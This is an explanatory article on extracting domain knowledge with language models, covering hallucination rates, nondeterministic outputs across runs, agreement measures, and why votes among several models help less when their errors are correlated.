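# Using several language models and consensus to extract domain knowledge

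## Extracting domain knowledge with language models

Knowledge extraction turns text about a subject into records that a computer can search and compare. A language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a request, can do much of this work. Given a manual or a scientific article, it returns a list of facts, a table, or a knowledge graph, which is a network whose nodes are things and whose links are the relations between them. But the output of a single run contains mistakes, and a second run often contains different ones. One response is to collect several outputs, from one or more models, and keep what they agree on.

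Language models are useful for extracting domain knowledge mostly because they are fast. *Extracting Ontology-Compliant Knowledge from Scientific Text Describing Irradiated Materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes eolas, a system that collects data on materials for fusion reactors. A human expert might need thirty to ninety minutes to extract the relevant data from one article, while eolas needs a few minutes. It outputs triples, which are short statements made of a subject, a relation and an object, such as "iron – has crystal structure – body-centred cubic". An ontology, a fixed vocabulary of classes and relations, limits what the triples can express.

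A knowledge item is a unit of output that can be checked separately, such as a triple, a value in a table, or a rule. The sentence "replace the seal every 8,000 hours and the oil every 2,000" holds two items, because one half could be right and the other wrong. Technical prose is dense with such items. In the reference set that Sbodio and colleagues built, 111 relevant passages from five articles yielded 1,314 triples, about twelve per passage. Consensus methods need units this small because two models will almost never write the same paragraph but can easily report the same number.

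### Documents and memory

Suppose an engineer wants to know how often to replace a pump's shaft seal. With extraction from documents, she can give a model the pump's manual, which contains the line "replace the shaft seal every 8,000 operating hours", and ask for every maintenance interval in it. She can then check each interval against the line it came from. The eolas interface makes this easy by showing the extracted values beside the original passage.

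Suppose a user has lost the manual for a pump, so she gives a language model the pump's name and asks for the service interval. This is elicitation from memory. The answer comes from the model's training, perhaps from the manual itself or from a forum post about an older version of the pump, and she has no source passage to check it against.

The two settings also differ in what counts as an error. Suppose the manual gives no interval for changing the oil, and the model, asked to extract one, returns 2,000 hours. That is an extraction error even if 2,000 hours is right for this pump, because the engineer asked what the manual contains and will cite the manual for the answer. In elicitation from memory, the same answer would be correct. In practice the settings overlap, because a model given a document can still draw on its training. The more detailed prompts for eolas tell the model to ignore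 anything that the passage does not contain.

### Four ways an output can be wrong

A hallucination, such as the invented oil interval, is an item stated as fact that is unsupported by the source or, if there is no source, false.

An omission is a true item within the task's scope that the output lacks. In an example from Sbodio and colleagues, one sentence in an article gives binding energies of 1.43, 0.73 and 0.41 electronvolts for oxygen, nitrogen and carbon. The graph that Meta's Llama 3 produced from this sentence lacks one property and its value, although the prompt included detailed instructions and worked examples. Omissions are harder to spot than inventions, because a reader who checks every item in the output against the text will find the invented items but not the missing ones, unless she also reads the whole text.

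A language model can also return malformed or incomplete output, such as "8,000" with no unit, a table row with a missing column, a list that stops halfway, or triples with a syntax error that prevents the next program from loading them. The output may contain the knowledge, but nobody can use it without fixing it first.

The last fault is instability, or run-to-run variance, in which the same model answers the same request differently each time. *Correct and consistent extraction*, a University of Maryland course note, illustrates this with terrapin jokes that differ on each run. Some models let the user fix the seed, the number that starts the random choices made in generating text, or lower the temperature, which controls how random those choices are. Some recent models, including GPT-5, offer neither setting. A fixed seed also doesn't make an answer more accurate. If the run it reproduces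 has the wrong seal interval, the engineer will get the same wrong interval every time and may think the answer is reliable because it repeats.

Precision and coverage capture most of the quality of an extraction. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct. Coverage, which many papers call recall, is the share of the correct items in scope that the output reports. Suppose the manual contains ten facts that the engineer wants, and the model returns eight items, six correct and two invented. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and coverage is 6/10, or 60%. A run can easily score high on one measure and low on the other. One that returns only three items, all correct, has 100% precision but 30% coverage, while one that returns thirty items, including all ten facts, has 100% coverage but 33% precision.

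Neither number measures how much the output varies between runs. Two runs can have the same coverage, each finding six of the ten facts, while sharing only two of them. Measuring coverage also requires a list of everything the output should contain. Someone can make that list for a manual, but there is no agreed list for "what a maintenance engineer should know about pumps", elicited from memory, so any coverage figure depends on whose list the evaluator picked.

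### How often current models guess

Models released in the autumn of 2026 still often give a wrong answer when they don't know the fact and could have declined to answer. The best public figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models, and they concern answers given from memory. The firm's test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), asks each model difficult short-answer questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. The model gets no documents or search tools, and is told to answer only if it is confident, because no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model then sorts each reply into one of four classes. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply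 that the value is uncertain without a reliable source counts as not attempted.

From these counts the firm computes what it calls the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the test, gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate, which could fairly be called a "guessing rate", covers only the questions that a model failed to get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly instead of partially or not at all. Because it excludes correct answers, it differs from the share of a model's answers that are wrong.

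The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the November figures come from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 4% |
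| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 28 October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 28 October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (max) | 17 November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 17 November 2026 | 59% |

Guessing rates vary very widely, and they don't track how much the models know. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. Its guessing rate of 11% means that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Artificial Analysis gives Opus 5.5 a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 48, which, with a guessing rate of 50%, implies about 65% right and 17% wrong. So Opus got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Ignoring partial answers, Carbon has a precision of about 93% and a coverage of 58%, as defined above, while Opus has about 79% and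 65%. Someone filling a database that nobody will check might well prefer Carbon.

These figures aren't error rates for everyday use, because Jackson and colleagues' method selects difficult questions, and a request for common knowledge would leave much less room for guessing. They also can't be compared with older figures, such as the 81% that Jackson and colleagues found for GPT-5 in 2025, because the October 2026 version of the test dropped the questions that had become too easy. The test now has 3,000 questions, and each model goes through them once, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

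Jackson and colleagues suggest that models guess even when their instructions discourage it because most tests give a point for a right answer and take nothing off for a wrong one, so a guess can only help. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) suggest that training also contributes. Finding out what a particular model does not know is expensive, so the training data probably contain few examples in which the right reply is "I don't know". These explanations are compatible, and both could also apply when the model is given a document. The University of Maryland note reports the same problem in models extracting data from a text. Asking for "NA" wherever the model could not confidently find a value had little success, though this is one teacher's experience and not a measurement. The note also recommends running the extraction several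 times and using an answer only if a high percentage of the attempts agree on it, which does not rely on the model to flag its own doubts.

### From one model's vote to several models

The idea goes back to self-consistency, a method that Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* to improve answers to arithmetic and common-sense questions. The usual practice was to have the model write out its reasoning once, always picking the most probable next word, and to take the answer at the end. Wang and colleagues instead had the same model pick words with some randomness, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem, and took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

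On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2 also improved, but only from 4.1% to 7.3%, so voting could not make up for a weak model. Wang and colleagues suggest that a problem can usually be solved correctly in several ways that all give the same number, while faulty reasoning goes wrong in different places and gives different numbers, so the votes for wrong answers are split.

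Weighting each answer by the probability that the model had assigned to it gave 74.1%, no better than a plain count, because the model assigned about the same probability to right and wrong solutions. Agreement across samples contained information that the model's confidence in any one sample did not, which is the main reason to hope that voting could help with extraction.

Self-consistency is harder to apply to extraction. Wang and colleagues note that it works only where the final answer comes from a fixed set, and that open-ended text would need some way to tell whether two outputs agree. Numbers at the end of a word problem are easier to compare than "Shaft seal: 8,000 h" and "replace the mechanical seal after 8,000 hours of operation". An extraction run can also return any number of items, whereas every sample in their experiments was an attempt at the same question. When an item is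 absent from a run, nobody can tell whether the model rejected it or missed it.

Sampling one model repeatedly also cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. If its training data gave the seal interval of an older pump, it may return 4,000 hours in all 40 responses, and the vote will be unanimous but wrong. Till and colleagues therefore argue for using several models. They hypothesize that models with different designs and training data are less likely to have the same gaps or to fill them with the same guess, so the other models can outvote one that is consistently mistaken. Their method divides a fixed number of responses equally among the models (ten each for 40 responses from four models), groups the responses that mean the same thing, and returns the answer with the largest group. It also uses the group sizes to calculate entropy, a measure of doubt that is zero when all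 the responses agree and rises as they scatter. They tested the method on multiple-choice and mathematical questions, where a simple program can decide whether two answers are the same, so their tests avoided the matching problem that arises in extraction.

For extraction, the procedure expands to four stages. The first stage queries each model once or several times with the same request and, if there is one, the same manual. The second, purification, removes or repairs items that are malformed, duplicate, off-topic or unsupported, so that a good item does not lose its vote over a missing unit and a repeated line does not count twice. The third stage matches items across outputs to find those that state the same fact. Matching that is too strict gives the two wordings of the seal interval one vote each, while matching that is too loose counts 4,000 hours and 8,000 hours as votes for the same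 item. The last stage, aggregation, merges the matched items into one output by a stated rule, such as keeping every item that at least two of three models returned.

When three models process the pump manual, only one returns an interval for greasing the bearings. That model may have extracted it from a footnote that the other two missed, or it may have generated a false number. The rule deletes the item in either case. An engineer who has the manual can look for the footnote, but one who doesn't may have only the votes to go on. Can agreement remove false and unstable items without also removing true ones?

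## How much results change from run to run

A single model can give different answers to the same prompt from run to run, even with settings that should prevent this. Knowing how much its answers vary is useful before comparing several models.

### Why identical requests give different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a score for every token that could come next, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random. The probabilities depend on the temperature, T. If z_i is the score of token i, then

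probability of token i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose the model has only two candidates for the seal interval, "8,000" with a score of 2 and "4,000" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "8,000" 73% of the time and "4,000" 27% of the time. At 0.5, it writes "8,000" 88% of the time and "4,000" 12% of the time. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random, so in theory the output should be the same every time.

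In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each later token depends on the text before it, so a small difference like this can change the rest of the answer.

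The differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server usually processes several users' requests together, as a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The engineer's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy the server is, which she can't see or control. This explanation comes from Thinking Machines Lab, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) adopts it. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) gives another common explanation, that the many parts of a graphics chip work at the same time and may finish in a different order on each run. Thinking Machines Lab argues that this is mostly not the cause, because the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result a thousand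 times in a row.

Rounding can only change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32, and compared the top-ranked token at 32,640 steps. Batching changed it at 62 steps, or 0.19%. All 62 were among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05, and running the text alone a second time changed nothing. An answer can have hundreds of steps, so even rare changes can affect many answers. When they had a model write out solutions to the GSM8K word problems, batching changed at least one token in 53.8% of the solutions.

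They also found that batching altered one model's scores at about 55% of steps when the text was 256 tokens long, but at none when it was 512 tokens long. Someone who tested only the longer text would wrongly conclude that the system always gives the same results.

Servers can avoid the problem by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers about Feynman. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports similar results for SGLang, a program for running models on one's own servers. In tests of 50 trials each, the normal mode produced as many as 18 different outputs per test, while the deterministic mode always produced one. Engineers who run an open model themselves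 can choose a deterministic mode, but customers of a commercial service have to take whatever mode the provider uses.

Rounding can affect accuracy as well as wording. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the twelve when numbers were stored in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, and zero when they were stored in 32 bits. That model writes long chains of reasoning, which give a small difference more steps in which to grow. The two models that answer without such chains varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Above temperature zero, rounding adds to the randomness of sampling, and *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that it matters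 mainly for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8.

The model may also have changed between two requests. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that a fixed seed or a temperature of zero does not protect against this, because these settings only reduce variation within one version of a model. For example, DeepSeek publicly documented ten releases of the model behind the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months, but a user who kept sending requests to that name could easily have missed the changes. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall examined offer dated or numbered versions, which are safer to use than a general name, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the version they receive is the one the developer evaluated.

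Providers make some changes without announcing them. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses where providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply and looked for abrupt shifts in the averages, which rounding alone would be unlikely to produce. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three affected models whose weights anyone can download, which users might expect to stay the same, and none affected the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius AI replied that it makes changes regularly.

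### Measuring the differences

Suppose the engineer asks twice for the maintenance intervals of the same five pump parts. The manual gives no interval for the oil, so the correct answer for the oil is a blank.

| Part | Manual | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaft seal | 8,000 h | 8,000 h | 8,000 h |
| Bearings | 500 h | 500 h | 500 operating hours |
| Coupling | 1,000 h | 1,000 h | 1,500 h |
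| Filter | 250 h | 250 h | (blank) |
| Oil | (blank) | 2,000 h | 2,000 h |

The spread of accuracy is the best run's accuracy minus the worst run's. Run 1 gets four of the five parts right and run 2 gets two, so the spread is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points.

In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) call the share of items that are identical in all runs, whether or not they are correct, the total agreement rate. They compute it both for the exact text and for the answer that the text expresses. Here the text is the same in all runs for two of the five items, the seal and the oil, so the rate for exact text is 40%. The bearing intervals also agree once a program has extracted the number, so the rate for answers is 60%.

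The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much the size of the output changes. The runs returned five and four items, with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.5/4.5, or 0.11.

Jaccard overlap is the number of items that two lists share, divided by the number of different items in the two lists together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

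With exact matching, the runs share two of the seven distinct items they contain in total, so the overlap is 2/7, or 0.29. For more than two runs, researchers usually average the overlap over all pairs.

Matching by meaning also counts equivalent items that are worded differently. Three of the five items in run 1 have an equivalent in run 2 (60%), and three of the four in run 2 have one in run 1 (75%), for an average of 67.5%. Software usually converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counts two items as a match if their embeddings are similar enough. This can wrongly match technical items with different values, such as "coupling: 1,000 h" and "coupling: 1,500 h", because their text is very similar.

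The same two lists are 29%, 40%, 60% or 67.5% alike, depending on the measure. Adding runs can lower the total agreement rate but never raise it, because one deviation is enough to break the agreement on an item. An average over pairs doesn't tend to fall as runs are added. Only the spread of accuracy requires comparing the answers with the manual. The other measures count the invented oil interval as agreement because it appears in both runs, which makes the results look more stable.

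Atil and colleagues applied these measures to five models from 2023 and 2024 on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with ten runs each at temperature zero and a fixed seed. On some sets, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 percentage points. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on half of the college mathematics questions, but it did not produce identical text in all ten runs on any of the questions. Longer answers were also less stable, which is a concern for extraction, where a single output may contain hundreds of items.

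Overall scores tend to be steadier than individual items. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, three runs of GPT-5 had success rates close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the 43 requirements. In *A Framework for Assessing LLM Consistency in Knowledge Engineering*, Saeedizade, Alharbi and colleagues re-examined 59 experiments from five studies by repeating them, using updated versions of the models, or substituting other models. The results were consistent with the original study in 81.4% of cases, despite some variation in individual outputs. Steady overall scores are useful for judging how good a method is on average, but anyone who wants the extracted list itself needs the individual items to be stable.

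### Thirty runs from memory

*Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) is the most detailed study of this kind of stability. It covers knowledge elicited from a model's memory, without a source document. Giordano and Razniewski started with one entity, such as the Babylonian king Hammurabi, and asked the model for all its knowledge of that entity as subject-relation-object triples. They then asked it which objects in those triples were named entities relevant to the topic. They repeated both steps for each new entity until no new ones appeared.

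The method comes from an earlier project, GPTKB, which had no limit on topic. Its single run cost $3,500 and stopped at about 100 million triples. Restricting the topic let Giordano and Razniewski finish each run and afford to repeat it. They chose ancient Babylon, the television comedy *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of large German companies. For each topic they ran GPT-4.1-mini ten times in English, at temperature zero, with the same starting entity. All 30 runs finished, and the Babylon runs took about three hours each.

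| Topic | Mean number of entities | Coefficient of variation | Exact overlap (Jaccard) | Matches by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babylon | 1,670 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 58.3% |
| *The Big Bang Theory* | 163 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 61.3% |
| DAX 40 | 274 | 0.13 | 0.51 | 69.0% |

Two Babylon runs typically produced about the same number of entities, but only a third of the distinct entities across the two lists appeared in both. Even when entities were matched by meaning, with a strict similarity threshold of 0.95, about 42% of those in one run had no counterpart in another.

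Low overlap doesn't always mean that runs contradict each other. One run gave 40 triples about Hammurabi and another gave only 14 of those 40, so the overlap is 14/40, or 0.35. For other entities, each run gave either the same triples or none. Two runs gave the same seven triples about the Celestial Bull, a creature from Babylonian myth, and the other eight gave none.

Giordano and Razniewski examined 20 entities from the first Babylon run that had no exact match in the second. For ten, the second run never reached the entity that had led to them in the first. For three, it reached that entity but did not produce the necessary relation. Two were missing because the model classified them differently, and the remaining five appeared under another name, such as "Marduk" for "God Marduk". So most of the differences in this small sample were real omissions, and many came from the recursive method,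 in which one missing entity removes everything the model would have reached through it. A single request for a list would not have this problem, nor would extraction from a manual, where the text determines what the model has to cover.

Results for well-known entities varied less between runs. Giordano and Razniewski measured popularity by the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts. In the Babylon runs, exact overlap rose from 0.22 for entities that are not in Wikidata to 0.51 for the most popular quarter, and matches by meaning rose from 48.7% to 72.3%. This is a problem for extracting specialist knowledge, because results vary most for obscure entities, where a language model would be most useful.

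Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 had almost no effect. Over ten Babylon runs at the higher temperature, the coefficient of variation was 0.08, exact overlap was 0.32, and 57.2% of entities matched by meaning. One possible explanation is that small differences grow so much through the recursion that random sampling adds little further variation. The result may not apply to simpler requests, but it suggests that setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate the variation between runs. Starting from ten different entities, from Hammurabi to the Hanging Gardens, made no real difference either, with an overlap of 0.33 and 57.9% matches.

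Changing the language had a large effect. Across ten languages, the number of entities ranged from 412 in Turkish to 11,759 in Italian (coefficient of variation 0.90). The Italian, German and French runs kept producing slight variants of the same entities, and Giordano and Razniewski stopped them after 96 hours. Only 21.8% of entities matched by meaning across languages, or 28.1% after machine translation into English. These percentages are hard to compare with the English ones because of translation errors and a different embedding model, but neither affects the differences in the number of entities.

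They also tried six models on Babylon, with two runs each. Only GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.3 70b finished. Llama 4 Scout had produced about 440,000 entities when its runs ended after 96 hours, including Iraq's central bank, founded in 1947, and identifiers that looked like Wikidata's but were often invented. Teuken 7b, a smaller model, repeated syllables endlessly and kept breaking the output format. The three models that finished differed a lot in how much they returned, with a coefficient of variation of 0.43. Their exact overlap was 0.27, not far below the 0.33 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1-mini, and 49.7% of entities matched by meaning. When one model returns an item that another lacks, the first model might also have dropped that item on its next run.

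### Keeping what the runs share

To get a more stable result, Giordano and Razniewski put nine runs on Babylon into three groups (runs 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9) and kept only the entities that appeared in every run of a group. They then compared the three resulting sets with each other. Matches by meaning rose from 58.3% to 75%.

The intersections contained 689, 564 and 671 entities, whereas a single run had about 1,670. The method used three times as many runs to produce a list about 60% shorter, and a quarter of its entities still had no match in the other intersections. Some of the improvement may also come from a change in what the lists contain, because the most popular entities are the most likely to remain after intersection and already matched 72.3% of the time without it.

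For the final version of each knowledge base, they used a less strict rule and kept every triple that appeared in at least three of the ten runs. This is a k-of-n rule, with k = 3 and n = 10. The number of Babylon triples that survive falls quickly as k rises:

| Minimum number of runs (k) | Babylon triples kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53,320 |
| 2 | 20,859 |
| 3 | 12,738 |
| 5 | 6,532 |
| 10 | 1,160 |

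About 61% of all triples appeared in only one run, though some of these were probably rewordings of other triples. Only 1,160 appeared in all ten runs, about a tenth of the number a single run produced.

The elbow method, which looks for the point where a curve stops falling steeply, gave k = 3 for all three topics. The chosen point is the one farthest from a straight line drawn between the two ends of the curve. For Babylon, the line runs from 53,320 at k = 1 to 1,160 at k = 10. At k = 3 the line is at about 41,700, roughly 29,000 above the curve, and the gap is smaller at k = 2 and k = 4. With k = 3, the Babylon knowledge base is about the same size as an average run, which had 11,671 triples.

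But the elbow method considers only the number of triples, not whether they are true. A threshold of k = 3 discards a lot of knowledge for little benefit if most triples that appear in only two runs are correct, and is far too lenient if many that appear in five runs are false. Giordano and Razniewski chose not to measure factual accuracy, so we can't tell from their study which is the case. The votes also all came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, so they are weaker evidence than votes from separate sources would be.

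### Repeatable and correct

Lowering the temperature, like fixing the seed, can make a wrong answer repeat. In *Toward Epistemic Stability*, Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) study industrial uses such as diagnosing faults in heating and cooling equipment. They note that a lower temperature can't correct gaps or outdated information in what the model learned in training. One of their methods repeats a request until two successive answers are sufficiently similar, and they treat that similarity only as a sign that the model has settled on an interpretation of the task.

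Atil and colleagues report the share of questions on which all ten runs gave the same answer and the share on which all ten were right. Subtracting the second from the first gives the share on which the model gave the same wrong answer ten times.

GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs to 50 of the 100 college mathematics questions, and 44 of those answers were correct. That is 88% accuracy, compared with 69% for all the answers in a typical run. Discarding the answers that changed between runs would therefore have raised accuracy but left half of the questions unanswered.

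One model answered 110 questions about public relations ten times each. All ten runs agreed on 102 questions, and 81 of those answers (79%) were right, barely better than the 76% of a typical run. On the other 21, the model gave the same wrong answer every time. It never got 22 questions right, and in 21 of those cases repeating the question would have given no hint of the error.

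## When agreement between models is evidence of truth

Repeating a question can't reveal a mistake that a model makes every time, but asking a different model might. Agreement between models is stronger evidence the less their mistakes overlap. If models from three companies made mistakes independently, they would be unlikely to all return the same wrong number, so a shared answer of 8,000 hours for the shaft seal would be good evidence. In practice their mistakes do overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence.

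### The argument from agreement

The full argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each model is right more often than it is wrong.
2. The models' errors are independent, so if one model is wrong about an item, the others are no more likely than usual to be wrong about it.
3. Models that are wrong give different wrong answers.
4. Therefore, an answer that several models share is probably true.

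The first two premises come from a theorem about voting that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. The encyclopedia entry *Jury Theorems* explains that the theorem concerns a group that chooses between two options, such as guilty and innocent, by majority vote. If all the voters have the same better-than-even chance of being right, and they vote independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows.

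Suppose three independent models are each right on 80% of items. All three are right 0.8³ = 51.2% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five such models, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if each of the three models were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right only 35.2% of the time, so voting would be less accurate than using one model.

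Condorcet's voters have only two options, so any two who are wrong also agree with each other. A service interval can be wrong in many ways. Suppose each model that is wrong picks one of ten wrong values at random. Three models that are each right 80% of the time still have an 89.6% chance that at least two return the right interval, but only a 1.2% chance that at least two return the same wrong one. In the remaining 9.2% of cases no two models agree, and the engineer knows she has to look the number up. When at least two models agree on an interval, it is right 98.7% of the time. Even if each model were right only 40% of the time, an interval that at least two agreed on would be right 77% of the time. Agreement on a specific number can therefore be much better evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no answer.

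Models that omit the same item, however, always agree, because a vote on whether the item belongs in the list has only two options. If two of three models miss the interval for greasing the bearings, for example, both return nothing for it.

### Run noise, a model's own bias and shared bias

Suppose the true seal interval is 8,000 hours, and a model answering from memory says 5,700. Its error is −2,300 hours. If models say 6,000 on average, perhaps because most web pages about the pump describe an older version, then −2,000 of the error is shared bias. If this model averages 5,500 over many runs, another −500 is its own bias. The remaining +200 is run noise, which will vary from run to run.

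Let a, b and c be the average squares of the shared bias, the model's own bias and the run noise, and suppose that the three are unrelated. If the engineer averages k runs from each of m models, the expected squared error is

a + b/m + c/(m × k)

Running one model repeatedly reduces only the noise, *c*. Adding models also reduces *b*, each model's own bias. Neither reduces *a*, the bias the models share.

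The same division applies to answers that can't be averaged, with the model's most frequent answer replacing its mean. In Atil and colleagues' experiment, one model repeated the same 21 wrong answers in all ten runs. Run noise can hardly explain this, but we can't tell from those runs whether the bias was specific to that model or shared by others.

### What correlation does to an average

Correlation measures how closely two models' errors move together. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. Suppose n models give equally noisy estimates, each with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their sum is n variances of σ² plus a covariance of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so

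variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With r = 0.5 and five models, the variance is σ²(0.5 + 0.1), or 0.6σ². Independent models would reach 0.6σ² with 1/0.6, or about 1.7 models, so the five are worth about 1.7 independent ones. In general, the effective number of models is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation r | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | No limit |
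|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

The last column is 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand models are worth less than two independent ones.

The effective number describes how much an average or a vote share fluctuates. How often the majority is right also depends on how the errors are spread across questions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a large panel converges on the truth if each model is more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of question, however much the difficulty varies. The panel fails only on questions where most of its members tend to be wrong. Two invented panels illustrate this by answering yes-or-no questions, with members voting independently on any given question.

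| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's accuracy | 95% on half the questions, 65% on the rest | 85% on nine-tenths of the questions, 35% on the rest |
| Average accuracy of one model | 80% | 80% |
| Correlation of errors | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Majority of three models | 86% | 87% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 90% |

With three models, panel B is slightly more accurate. But its accuracy has a ceiling of 90%, because its models are usually wrong on a tenth of the questions. Panel A has no such ceiling.

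Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate where error stops falling if correlated errors arise in a particular way. They give each model a hidden score on each question. Part of the score is the same for all the models and reflects how easy the question is for language models in general. The rest is specific to each model. A model gets the question wrong if its score falls below a cutoff. If every model has accuracy α and every pair of scores has correlation ρ, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

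Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. In a very large panel the individual parts of the scores cancel out, so the shared part alone decides whether most models are wrong, and the formula gives the share of questions on which they are. With α = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, Φ⁻¹(0.2) is −0.84, dividing by √0.5 gives −1.19, and 11.7% of the bell curve lies below that. An unlimited number of these models would therefore make more errors than three independent ones, which are wrong 10.4% of the time.

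Turkmen and colleagues prove this limit for the best possible way of combining the answers, so no voting rule can get below it. Their ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is higher than the correlation between the errors themselves, so it doesn't belong in the formula for n_eff. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fits a similar model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks and reports that dependence can also change the best threshold, the number of votes k required in a k-of-n rule.

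### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of whether models that get a question wrong give different wrong answers. It uses 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from Helm, a public leaderboard run at Stanford, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from another leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. On Helm the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

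Some of the agreement on wrong answers would occur even if the models had nothing in common, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. These errors harm a vote equally whether they come from shared training data or from a plausible wrong option.

More worryingly, accurate models agreed on wrong answers more than weak ones did. On Helm, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points. An increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised that agreement by 5 or 6 points if the other model was of average accuracy, and by more if the other was better than average. An engineer who picks the best model from each of three companies may therefore get less variety in their errors than she expects.

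*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether models make errors on the same items. Nine models from seven families (each family built by one developer on a common base) read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task resembles checking an extracted item against its source passage. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

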